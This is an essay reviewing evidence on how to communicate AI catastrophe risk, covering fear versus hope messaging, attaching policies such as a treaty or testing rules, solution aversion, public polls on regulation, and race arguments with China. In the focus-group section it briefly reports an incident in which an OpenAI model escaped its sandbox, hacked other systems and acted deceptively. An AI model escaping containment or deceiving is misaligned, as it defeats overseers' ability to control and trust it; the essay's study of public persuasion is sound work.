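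Which message people read made no difference to how many said they would write. But 59% of those who read the positive message sent the letter, compared with 46% of those who read the negative one. An experiment that only asked about intentions would have missed this difference. Across the whole study, 87% said they wanted to contact their representative and 54% did.

The gap of 13 percentage points is weaker evidence than it looks. If the groups were about equal in size, chance alone would produce a gap this large around 6% of the time. The paper's own analysis, which adjusts for people's emotions, does find a significant effect, but it left out the people who read no message, so it can't show whether the positive message made people more likely to send the letter or the negative one made them less likely. The positive message also called for collective action, while the negative one only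 described the danger. The positive message made people more hopeful and less worried, but neither feeling explained who sent the letter, which fits the suspicion that hope isn't what moves people to act.

Worry did seem to help in one group, the most active and radical third of supporters. Those who were more worried by the message were more likely to send the letter. The AI safety movement may contain many such people, who respond well to warnings that would discourage a wider audience. Results from real email campaigns also conflict. The paper cites one set of three experiments in which positive emails got more people to sign a petition or join an organisation, and another set of five in which negative emails got more signatures.

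The largest test, *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026), compared 17 messages on 31,324 Americans. The most consistently effective message described climate campaigns that had succeeded, such as the Sunrise Movement's push for the Inflation Reduction Act, and told people that joining in would make them happier and connect them with others. It increased public advocacy, such as signing up for newsletters or committing to attend a march, by 10 percentage points (d = 0.30), and political advocacy, such as signing petitions or writing to representatives, by 6 points (d = 0.16). A message that paired frightening consequences with solutions did less well, but it also emphasized injustice, so fear may not explain the weaker result.

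This message had a much larger effect than the 12 earlier ones about society solving the problem, probably because it linked success to the reader's own action. It said that people had got a law passed by doing what the reader was about to do. Participants also wrote about their own experiences of collective action, which takes more involvement than reading. Follow-up experiments suggested that the information about success and the promise of good feelings each contributed, and that neither worked as well alone.

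A different message, an appeal to patriotism, worked best for getting people to write letters, which the researchers delivered to representatives. It raised the odds of writing by 27%, which would take the share of people who wrote from 41% to about 47%. Madalina Vlasceanu, one of the senior researchers, told The Stanford Daily in *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) that scaring people "doesn't work" for collective action. That is too strong given the Canadian radicals, but the megastudy suggests that evidence of past success works better than another description of the danger. Whether the effect lasts is unknown, because only a quarter of participants answered a second survey two weeks later.

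The treaty warning could apply this by mentioning the public campaigns against radioactive fallout that preceded the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests. It already says that governments have limited nuclear weapons, but adding the campaigns would show readers that people in their position have helped bring about a treaty before.

### Hope in AI safety communication

People who worry about AI catastrophe have also tried to describe futures worth reaching. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, held a worldbuilding contest. Entrants had to imagine a 2045 in which human-level AI had existed for at least five years and there had been no major wars or other global catastrophes. They wrote a timeline of how this world came about and short stories about a day in it.

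The timeline is a kind of route, but it is an invented history in which governments and companies make good decisions, and it includes nothing for the reader to do. The contest may have affected the entrants more than their readers. Building a world takes sustained effort, like the in-depth experiences that did best in the climate meta-analysis, while reading a finished entry is closer to "Our Bright Climate Future". The stories might still have an advantage over a blog post, because storytelling did well in the Geneva meta-analysis.

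The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes beneficial technology, runs a programme called Existential Hope. The philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord introduced the term in 2015, as a counterpart to existential risk, to mean the chance that something extremely good happens. The programme publishes interviews in which scientists and others describe futures they would like to see, mostly without explaining how to reach them. Its scenarios for 2035 come closer to doing so. In one, society relies on powerful but limited AI tools and avoids building autonomous general systems. Governments could choose to do this, so citizens could ask them to.

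Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written one essay of each kind. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) mostly describes the benefits AI could bring, though it also proposes a strategy for democracies to stay ahead in AI. It predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and covers mental health, poverty, democracy and work. Amodei argues there that people need hope as well as fear to motivate them.

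*The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) begins with the dangers and proposes defences against each, such as better ways to inspect what AI systems are doing, transparency laws and controls on chip exports. This is much closer to Nabi's sequence of threat followed by remedy. But companies and governments would carry out nearly all of these defences, so for an ordinary reader the essay resembles the messages about society solving the problem, which had an effect of 0.05. Some readers may be reassured that the head of an AI company has a plan. Others will suspect a sales pitch, and in the 2024 essay Amodei gave that risk as a reason he usually says little about AI's benefits.

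None of the experiments on AI messages in the previous section tested these visions. The Oxford experiment came closest with its hopeful article, but it measured people's opinions and intentions, not whether they wrote letters.

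## Does it help to attach a concrete policy to a warning about AI?

Attaching a concrete policy to a warning about AI probably helps, but nobody seems to have tested it properly. In experiments on health, adding a remedy to a frightening message did more than making the message scarier. For AI there are only partial tests, focus groups and polls, which suggest that people welcome specific safety measures. But research on other subjects shows that a remedy people dislike can make them doubt the danger.

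### What a clean test needs

A researcher would randomly assign people to read one of four texts: the bare warning from the first section, the treaty warning from that section, a text that proposes the treaty and the letter without describing a catastrophe, or a neutral description of AI. The table shows what the EPPM predicts for each.

| | No remedy | Treaty and letter |
|---|---|---|
| **No threat** | Neutral text: people have no reason to act | Treaty proposal: people see no danger and ignore the advice |
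| **Threat** | Bare warning: threat exceeds efficacy, so people avoid the subject, play it down or reject the message | Treaty warning: people act, provided that they believe in the remedy |

This design measures the effect of the threat with and without the remedy. Suppose people rate their willingness to write a letter from 1 to 7, and the averages are 3.0 for the neutral text, 3.1 for the treaty proposal, 2.8 for the bare warning and 3.7 for the treaty warning. The threat then lowers willingness by 0.2 without the remedy and raises it by 0.6 with it. The difference of 0.8 is the interaction that the EPPM requires. If the bare warning scored 3.2 instead, there would still be an interaction, of 0.4, but Witte's claim that a warning without a remedy backfires would be wrong.

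The treaty proposal without a warning is the easiest text to leave out. Without it, a researcher could learn whether a warning works better with a treaty proposal attached, but not whether adding the warning helps the proposal. If people liked the proposal just as much on its own, campaigners would have no reason to frighten them.

The researcher must also measure perceived efficacy, with separate questions about the treaty and the reader's own letter. The researcher must ask about fear and defensiveness before offering readers the chance to write a letter. Everyone has to get this offer so that the researcher can count letters, but it gives a remedy to the people who have just read the bare warning.

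A study would need about 650 readers for each of four texts, or 2,600 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.22, the gap Tannenbaum and colleagues found between fear appeals with and without efficacy statements. The six factorial studies analysed by Peters and colleagues imply a much larger interaction of about 0.62, which a study of 330 people could detect. A small study could therefore test the strong version of the theory on AI, and even the weak version would need fewer people than the Georgia State experiment on AI's benefits and harms.

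### The nearest experiments

No experiment on AI warnings seems to have included all four texts. The Oxford experiment described in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* comes closest, but all three of its articles described the danger, so no participant read about the remedies without it.

In June 2026 two economists registered *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial with 1,500 planned participants and support for AI regulation among its outcomes (Bottan and Preuss, 2026). Participants would watch a video on how technology can replace workers, one on how it can make workers more productive, or, in the control group, one on an unrelated idea in economics. The trial also varies whether people read about who owns the assets that AI may make more valuable, and whether the questions begin by mentioning advances in AI. The video about replacing workers is a mild threat, so the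 trial could show whether such a threat increases demand for regulation. It could not show whether attaching a policy to the threat helps, because none of the three factors is a remedy.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, has measured signatures on a real petition, which are closer to action. In its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab wrote that "virtually no empirical research exists" on how to mobilise people around AI governance. It then ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. According to the essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), participants read about different harms from AI, and over a quarter had signed the petition, which called for AI regulation, by the end. The lab varied the harm but not the remedy, so the trial can't show whether more people would have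 signed after reading why regulation might work.

*The effects of fear appeals on reactance in climate change communication* (2024) reports an experiment that varied both how threatening a message was and whether it called for individual change or policy change. The more threatening messages frightened people more, but the effect of threat on any outcome did not differ significantly between the two types of appeal. People felt that the calls for individual change threatened their freedom more, and reacted against them more strongly.

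This is mildly good news for AI campaigns, since most remedies for AI catastrophe are policies. The treaty warning combines a policy with a request that the reader do something tonight, so it might provoke some of the same reaction as appeals for individual action.

### Reactions to named policies

Engagious, a consultancy, held two rounds of focus groups on AI risk in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial as they listen to show how they are reacting to each part of a script. The script began with current problems such as job losses and harm to children, went on to emerging and future dangers, and ended with six policies:

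- The Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks.
- AI companies have to report worrying incidents.
- Companies must have a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.
- The US tightens export controls on AI chips.
- States can pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing.
- Citizens get more say over data centres.

Participants in the July round supported these policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. This doesn't necessarily contradict the EPPM's prediction that people who see no threat will ignore a remedy, because the theory is about what moves people to act, and approving of a policy in a focus group takes no effort. The policies also address other worries. Someone who dismisses the risk of extinction might want chip controls because of China, or a say over data centres because of electricity bills.

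So the extinction warning may be unnecessary for a campaign that needs only approval. It might still matter for getting people to write letters, but the focus groups didn't measure that.

Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly. They distrusted bureaucracy and were more receptive to specific measures than to the idea of "more regulation". Polls show a similar pattern. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from October 2026, reported in 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter government regulation of AI. That 19-point gap is wider than the gap for any of the specific measures below, which come from a June survey of 1,007 likely voters in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

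| Measure | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 88% | 83% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 72% | 72% |
| Export controls on AI to adversaries | 61% | 72% |
| National-security testing by the government | 56% | 65% |
| Coordination with allies on standards | 55% | 49% |

The two polls used different questions and samples, so the comparison is rough. The off-switch question was also easy to agree with, because it asked only whether people agreed with having one, without mentioning how it would work or what it would cost. Still, the two questions about testing suggest that wording affects who supports a policy. Republicans and Democrats supported safety testing equally, while national-security testing was more popular with Republicans.

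Some liberals in the August groups liked the specific policies but expected companies to flout them or the government to enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" These are doubts about response efficacy, and naming a policy doesn't resolve them. Someone who proposes testing in a warning could also explain who would run the tests and what would happen to a company that failed.

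British voters seem to want similar detail. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* describes dial tests of five policy messages. The strongest messages identified the people responsible and the decision they face, explained the stakes and proposed a response. Because these messages contained both a remedy and someone to blame, the tests can't separate the effects of the two.

### Making the threat plausible

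In July, the policies did better than the case for worrying about catastrophe. The July script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the August round, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that people no longer dismissed the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

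In the EPPM's terms, the story raised perceived susceptibility, the part of perceived threat that is hardest to raise in a warning about extinction. It therefore makes sense to use a real case to show that AI systems can escape control, and then propose a policy.

However, these were small focus groups run by a consultancy, with no control condition, and nobody heard the policies or the dangers alone. Between the rounds Engagious also added an acknowledgement that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have helped. Participants also hear one another's reactions, so one horrified person can affect the rest. Engagious published no scores, so readers can't judge how large the "sizable persuasive effect" of the incident was.

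### Solution aversion

Attaching a policy can also weaken a warning. Campbell and Kay argued in *Solution Aversion* (2014) that people who dislike the solution to a problem become more inclined to doubt the problem. Campbell said in Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014) that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

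In one of their four studies, Republicans read a scientific statement about how much temperatures would rise. Only 22% believed temperatures would rise at least that much when the text proposed government regulation as the solution, compared with 55% when it proposed a free-market solution, such as innovation in green technology. VICE News reported that the effect was greatest among people with the strongest belief in the free market. Similarly, liberals who supported gun control were more likely to play down violent break-ins when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

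If AI warnings work the same way, proposing a treaty could undo some of the effect of describing extinction. Suppose the imaginary reader from the first section, who scored 22 on threat and 23 on efficacy after the treaty warning, strongly dislikes international bodies. On reaching the treaty, the reader decides that the warning is exaggerated and lowers both answers about likelihood and personal risk by two points. The threat total falls to 18, and the discriminating value rises from +1 to +5. Witte's formula would count this as a move towards danger control, although the reader is only less worried. A researcher looking for solution aversion should therefore compare people's threat ratings with and without the remedy, rather than rely on the difference between threat and efficacy.

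Remedies for AI catastrophe are likely to put off different people:

**A treaty** conflicts with a belief in national sovereignty. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked participants beforehand whether their country should work with others on global problems even at some cost to its sovereignty. Researchers could use a question like this to check whether people who say no become more sceptical of the danger after reading about a treaty. Their reaction may depend on how a campaigner presents the treaty. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups feared that if the US regulated itself, nothing would bind China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement, which would limit both countries.

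**A ban** conflicts with a belief in free markets, and with the interests of people who use AI at work or hope it will cure diseases. When pollsters ask people to choose between a ban and safety standards, most choose the standards, so a ban probably gives more readers a motive to decide that the danger is overblown than standards would. But a ban does match the scale of the threat, because stopping AI development is an obvious response if AI could kill everyone.

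**A testing rule** should cause the least aversion because it has equal support in both parties. But a reader who has just learned that AI could end humanity may doubt that something as small as a government test would prevent it, or conclude that a danger a test can fix isn't so serious.

A campaigner choosing among these remedies has to weigh aversion against response efficacy, because a drastic remedy may lose people who dislike it and a mild one may seem useless to people who took the warning seriously. Leaving the remedy out doesn't avoid the problem, because sceptical readers may guess what the campaigner wants and react to that. They could easily take a bare warning about AI as the start of an argument for a ban.

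Presenting the same policy differently may help. Diffusion's *UK Compass* found that, of the approaches it tested, only describing AI regulation as reining in the power of tech billionaires appealed to supporters of both the Green Party and the right-wing populist party Reform UK. Even among Reform voters, a majority preferred it to a pro-business alternative. But the study measured which argument people preferred, not whether it made them more willing to believe in the danger.

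Nobody seems to have tested solution aversion on AI warnings. The effect could be weaker for AI than for climate change, because Americans had argued about climate regulation along party lines for years before the experiments. Campbell and Kay wanted further research with larger samples. A simple way to test for the effect would be to give all participants the same warning, paired with either a treaty, a ban, a testing rule or no policy, and ask them how likely a catastrophe is.

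### Frightening language from scientists

A concrete recommendation might also protect the credibility of the person giving the warning. In the Dutch experiment *Climate change or catastrophe?* (2024), 241 people read a made-up interview with a climate scientist, who used either fearful or neutral language and made either an abstract or a concrete recommendation about what to do. Fearful language did not harm the scientist's credibility when it came with a concrete recommendation. This combination also strengthened people's intentions to act in environmentally friendly ways, apparently by making them feel more able to do so.

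The experiment had about 60 people per version, so it could reliably detect only differences of around d = 0.5 or larger between any two versions and might have missed a moderate loss of credibility. It supports making a remedy specific, but because every version included some recommendation, it doesn't show what happens when a scientist offers none.

A larger Dutch survey of almost 1,000 people (van Sebille, 2026) found that, overall, a climate scientist who wrote in an advocating tone seemed more credible than one who wrote neutrally. This offers some reassurance to scientists who fear that recommending anything will make them look biased.

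An AI scientist who says "society must take this seriously" would be making an abstract recommendation; "write to your representative and ask for mandatory testing" would be a concrete one. The Dutch result may not fully apply to warnings about AI, because people can change their own environmental habits but can't test an AI system themselves.

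## Do people believe AI can be controlled, or do they see it as inevitable?

Most Americans want the government to regulate AI but doubt that it will do so well. Pollsters seem to have rarely asked directly whether people think AI can be stopped, but the answers to related questions suggest that most people still see building more powerful AI as a choice.

Someone deciding whether to write the letter in the treaty warning could doubt that rules can keep AI under control, that governments will adopt them, that companies will obey them, or that an ordinary person can influence any of this.

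### Confidence in governments and companies

Most of the evidence from recent polls concerns governments and companies. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. CBS News and YouGov polled 2,064 in May, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,320 in June and July. Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops* gives a figure from a 2026 survey by Bentley University and Gallup. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* includes results from the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland). Some questions in the table are shortened or paraphrased.

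| Question | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much confidence do you have in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively? | Gottfried and colleagues | 67% not too much or none |
| Will the federal government enact policies that ensure AI is used appropriately? | CBS News | About two-thirds said no |
| Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 68% too little, 22% about right, 8% too much |
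| How much confidence do you have in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly? | Gottfried and colleagues | 59% not too much or none |
| Do you trust businesses to use AI responsibly? | Harici | 31% not at all |
| Do AI developers have the public's interests and safety in mind? | *From Catastrophic to Concrete* | 42% no, 33% yes |

On the first question, people might lack confidence because they think no government could regulate AI effectively, or because they distrust the present one. The party figures suggest the second reason. Between 2024 and 2026, when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share with little or no confidence rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. If people mainly doubted that anyone could control AI, a change of president shouldn't have mattered so much.

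Americans are also unusually distrustful of their government when it comes to regulating AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that, internationally, an average of 54% of people trusted their own government to regulate AI, with 81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia. The US had the lowest share of any country in the study, 31%, according to Developments Today's *A widening global split over artificial intelligence*. A warning that asks for government action might therefore work less well in the US than in Singapore.

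A treaty also depends on other governments. The two countries it most needs are the US and China, and people trust both less than the EU to regulate AI. Across 25 countries in a 2025 Pew survey, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the US and 27% for China.

Americans also disagree about who should act. The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News poll from early 2026 which found that voters trusted neither party to handle AI adequately. When the Annenberg centre asked in the spring whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were unsure. A campaigner who writes only that "we need regulation" leaves many readers to imagine a regulator they don't trust.

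The fourth doubt, about one's own influence, is the least studied. No recent national poll seems to have asked people whether they could personally affect what happens with AI. Seismic's respondents tended to see AI and technological change as things that happen to them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) describes focus groups in which young Americans worried that AI was shifting power towards companies and employers. Neither finding shows how many people would think it futile to write a letter, which is what a letter-writing campaign most needs to know.

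### Wanting control and expecting it

Large majorities want control over AI even if they doubt they will get it. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, and 8% disagreed. Given a choice between no regulation and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation.

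These answers suggest that respondents don't see such systems as inevitable. But people can want things they consider impossible, and the survey didn't ask whether companies or governments could hold back.

People can expect powerful AI soon and still think it can be stopped. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 49% of respondents expected superhuman AI within five years, but that figure doesn't show how many thought it could be prevented. A pollster could separate the two beliefs by asking when people expect superhuman AI if governments do nothing, and when they expect it if governments try to prevent it.

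A German government survey came closer to asking about control. In June 2023, it asked 1,506 people aged 14 and over whether they agreed with the statement "I fear AI will become uncontrollable". *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) modelled the answers and estimated that about 70% agreed. About 90% thought there should be legal requirements for AI, so most people who feared losing control must still have wanted rules.

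### Does doubt reduce support for regulation?

Cremaschi and colleagues also conclude that support for legal requirements depends strongly on "perceived policy adequacy". Respondents said whether the EU's planned AI rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough, so this measures opinions about strictness rather than response efficacy.

| View of the EU's rules | Share wanting legal requirements for AI |
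|---|---|
| Not strict enough | 93% |
| Appropriate | 92% |
| Don't know | 88% |
| Too strict | 73% |

Almost all of the difference comes from people who found the rules too strict, about 11% of the sample. They presumably wanted less regulation in general, so we can learn little from the result about whether people support rules more when they expect them to work. Only about 23% had heard of the EU's rules, so many of the others must have been guessing.

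People who feared losing control of AI were more likely to want stricter regulation. Among those who strongly agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable, 48% said the EU's rules were not strict enough, compared with 14% of those who somewhat disagreed. One would expect the opposite if the fear had made people feel that rules were useless.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* provides newer and broader evidence from 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They rated how strongly they agreed that "AI requires regulation" on a seven-point scale. People who saw AI as riskier agreed more strongly, while trust in government made no significant difference. This fits the American polls, in which most people want the government to regulate AI even though most distrust its ability to do so.

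These results are all correlations, and trust in a government isn't quite the same as a belief that its rules would work. They also concern opinions rather than actions. Someone who considers a treaty hopeless might support it but not write letters for it.

### "AI is coming whatever anyone does"

Two ideas could lead people who doubt particular governments to believe that nobody can do anything. The first is that AI is inevitable. At Senate hearings in 2023, William Dally of the chip company Nvidia said that because anyone can get the published algorithms, the "AI genie is already out of the bottle". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses this and other testimony and finds that people from the industry frequently suggested AI's development was unavoidable.

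There are serious arguments that AI development is inevitable. Thousands of researchers know how to build AI systems, their methods are public, and the possible profits are enormous. If one company stops, its staff and customers can go to another. Computing also gets cheaper, so a project that only a giant company can afford today may be within reach of a much smaller one in ten years. A law to stop development would have to hold everywhere for a long time, and a single failure could be enough to defeat its purpose.

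But the most powerful systems need huge numbers of specialised chips as well as published algorithms. The AI Policy Institute's report describes licensing and built-in hardware checks as ways to control who can train and run such systems. The algorithms would remain public, but these measures could make them much harder to use at the largest scale.

The best-known case for trying to slow AI is *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a 2022 essay by Katja Grace, who ran the AI Impacts survey of arguments described earlier. Grace pointed out that people have held back many potentially valuable technologies, including human cloning, gene drives (which spread a gene through a wild population), geoengineering and nuclear power. In the 1970s, biologists themselves paused some experiments on recombinant DNA until they had agreed on safety rules. Grace argued that slowing AI doesn't require a world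 government or a permanent ban, because a delay can be useful in itself.

Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* gives the more familiar example of smartphones. They came to seem a fact of life, but school districts across the US started banning them after evidence of harm to teenagers' mental health. The article also advises paying attention to who claims that AI is inevitable and why. A chip company, for example, gains if customers and lawmakers believe the claim, which is a fair reason for suspicion but doesn't make the claim false.

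The precedents on Grace's list show that people sometimes hold back a useful technology, but AI could still be unusually hard to hold back. Human cloning offers little profit and no military advantage, and a school can ban phones without worrying about a rival school. The closest parallel may be biological weapons, which most countries agreed to give up in a 1972 treaty. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a vast secret programme.

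*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) uses history to question long-term predictions about technology. Its criticism applies to confident forecasts of doom as well as of progress. A campaigner who says AI will certainly kill everyone within ten years is also presenting the future as inevitable, unless the warning makes clear that the outcome depends on what people do.

### "If we stop, China will build it"

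In the second story, a country could stop but would be foolish to. Swartz writes in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, have argued that regulation could make the US lose its lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Cruz as saying that the way to beat China is "to outrace them in innovation" rather than burden developers with European-style rules.

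Some Democrats have accepted this argument as well as Republicans. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how members of the Biden administration came to think that human-level AI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would have a lasting advantage. If all three are true, coming second by a few months could be as bad as not competing.

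A simple calculation shows why the argument is powerful. Suppose an American official assigns +10 to the US building superhuman AI first, −10 to China building it first, 0 to neither country building it, and −100 to a catastrophe. Suppose also that the US wins if it races, and that the AI is equally dangerous whoever builds it.

| Chance of catastrophe | US races | US stops, China builds | Chance of China also stopping that would justify a US halt |
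|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +4.5 | −14.5 | No chance is high enough |
| 20% | −12 | −28 | 57% |
| 50% | −45 | −55 | 18% |

If China is certain to continue, racing is better in every row, even where the race has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, so the official can think AI is terribly dangerous and still want to build it.

The last column shows where the race argument is weak. With a 50% chance of catastrophe, the US should stop if there is more than an 18% chance that China will do the same. A treaty could raise that chance, because each country would stop only if the other did, as long as each could check. So the race argument is much stronger against a one-sided halt than against the treaty warning. In the top row, however, racing is better than even a perfect treaty. People who think AI is fairly safe will therefore reject a treaty whatever they think of China, and an argument that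 seems to be about China may really be about how dangerous AI is.

Grace makes the related point that whether countries are in an arms race depends on what the winner gets. In the table, the advantage of racing over letting China build the AI falls from 19 points to 10 as the danger rises, and would vanish if catastrophe were certain. Chinese officials face the same danger, which gives them a reason to stop too.

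The two stories are also hard to reconcile. Transformer reports that US policy came to rely on restricting China's access to chips. If those restrictions can slow China, AI development isn't unstoppable. People who believe in export controls already accept that governments can slow AI, but they disagree with the treaty's supporters about whose AI to slow.

### What the public makes of the race

The AI race matters to Americans, but not overwhelmingly. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% of 3,488 adults said it was extremely or very important for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important. Republicans were more likely to call it extremely or very important (54%) than Democrats (34%) or adults under 30 (26%). More people thought China was ahead (36%) than thought the US was (12%), and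 a third weren't sure.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* presents a public more in line with the White House than Pew's survey does. The two surveys used different scales, and RAND's title calls leadership "crucial", while Pew's results allow for lukewarm support. People can also value leadership without wanting to sacrifice safety for it. Gallup found in 2025 that Americans favoured both advancing AI and keeping rules for safety and data security.

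Pollsters have asked people to choose between caution about AI and staying ahead of China. Swartz reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters Change Research surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules, even if the US might lose its lead over China as a result. Republicans were more divided, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it. In a Fox News poll described in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), about eight in ten voters favored careful development to manage risks, and two in ten favored rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

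The Change Research question is the better test because it mentions that caution could mean losing leadership. Fox's choice between being careful and being fast makes caution sound sensible without mentioning that risk. But even the Change Research question mentions only a loss of leadership, and people might answer differently if they imagined a Chinese AI system breaking into American power stations.

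Support for international rules on AI is weakest in the United States and China, the two countries racing to develop it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, while people in the other five countries it covered preferred international regulation. This doesn't show that talk of a race caused the difference, but warnings that call for a treaty have to persuade people in these two countries in particular.

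### What happened when someone slowed AI down in 2026

Several events in 2026 tested whether anyone can slow AI. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to a Lawfare analysis from October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The models came back on 1 July. Even an administration whose president says the US must have the most powerful AI systems in the world can take a leading model off the market.

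Companies have also held back their own models. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to a vetted group of partners because the model could find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in internal safety tests.

But these decisions applied only to releasing models, not developing them. A company can withhold a model and still use what it learned to build the next one. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in the newsletter *AI #195*, so the public waited only weeks for a new model.

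Anthropic went further in November by delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), as Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

A 42-day delay at one leading company, Anthropic, would postpone the danger by about 5 to 7% of that time, or two to three days, because its smaller-scale research and its competitors' work would continue. At that ratio, Anthropic would have to wait 14 to 21 years to postpone the danger by one year. The ratio surely wouldn't hold that long, and the estimate comes from a model, but it shows how little one company can do alone.

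Both people who think AI is inevitable and people who want a treaty can cite this estimate. If a one-company delay does so little because rivals keep working, a delay that bound all of them should do far more. More than 1,100 AI workers seem to agree. They signed a petition asking the US to support international tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to EMARKETER's *Americans doubt US AI leadership as China gains an edge in perception*.

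The events show that people can delay an AI system. They provide little evidence on whether governments could hold back the whole field for years, because none has tried.

The June order doesn't seem to have reassured the public. In the Annenberg centre's summer survey, which began four days after the order, 68% of respondents thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 65% in the spring. The change is within the margin of error. Many respondents may not have heard of the order, or may not have counted a sudden withdrawal as regulation.

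### Does hearing that AI can't be slowed make people give up?

An experiment could test whether telling people that AI is inevitable makes them less willing to act, but nobody seems to have run a randomized one. That question is separate from whether AI can actually be slowed.

A few experiments have looked at the AI race. In the 2018 survey experiment in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, all participants first read that an AI arms race between the US and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. One quoted a security official saying that the US should invest heavily to stay ahead. The other two warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other Stephen Hawking.

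The article about staying ahead did little to change people's views on investing in military AI or cooperating with China. The Musk article led to a 27% drop in agreement that the US should invest more in military AI. The Hawking article gave a similar warning but had no clear effect, so it is hard to say whether the argument, the messenger or chance explains the Musk result.

The experiment also couldn't isolate the effect of the race story, because even the control group had just read that a race was beginning. Support for investment and support for cooperation were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05), which suggests that many people didn't see them as alternatives. Americans in the newer polls likewise want both leadership and safety.

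A more worrying result comes from an experiment in China that reminded some internet users of the competition with the US over AI or of American sanctions. The finding is the title of the 2025 paper, *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China*. National rivalry may make people more willing to give up a protection. But the experiment was about privacy rather than safety from catastrophe, and Chinese users may react differently from Americans.

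A much smaller test, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, asked 42 members of an online forum channel how likely the US and China were to cooperate on AI. About half first imagined being the US president during a crisis set off by a Chinese breakthrough. With so few people, the test could reliably detect only a very large effect (around d = 0.9), so it serves best as an idea for a larger study.

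Researchers could easily test the effect of telling people that AI is inevitable. Everyone would read the treaty warning, followed at random by a sentence saying that AI will be built whatever governments do, a sentence saying that governments have held back dangerous technologies before, or nothing. The researchers would need to measure both support for the treaty and how many people write letters. Detecting a rise in letter-writing from 41% to 47% would take about 1,100 people per group. If the inevitability sentence reduced letter-writing but not support, that would explain how doubt about government can coexist with such high demand for regulation.

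The belief that AI development is inevitable may have its greatest effect on legislators. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal concluded at the hearings that a pause in AI development would not happen, though he knew many experts had called for one. The paper argues that this belief makes a legislator's job easier, and cites a writer on capitalism who called opposing a natural phenomenon "a waste of time and mental energy". The hearings can't show that the belief changed any votes, since a senator might also call a pause impossible because colleagues oppose it. But if senators believe it, a letter with examples of governments slowing a technology may be more useful than one that only appeals to fear.

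## Do dire warnings lead to fatalism, avoidance or denial?

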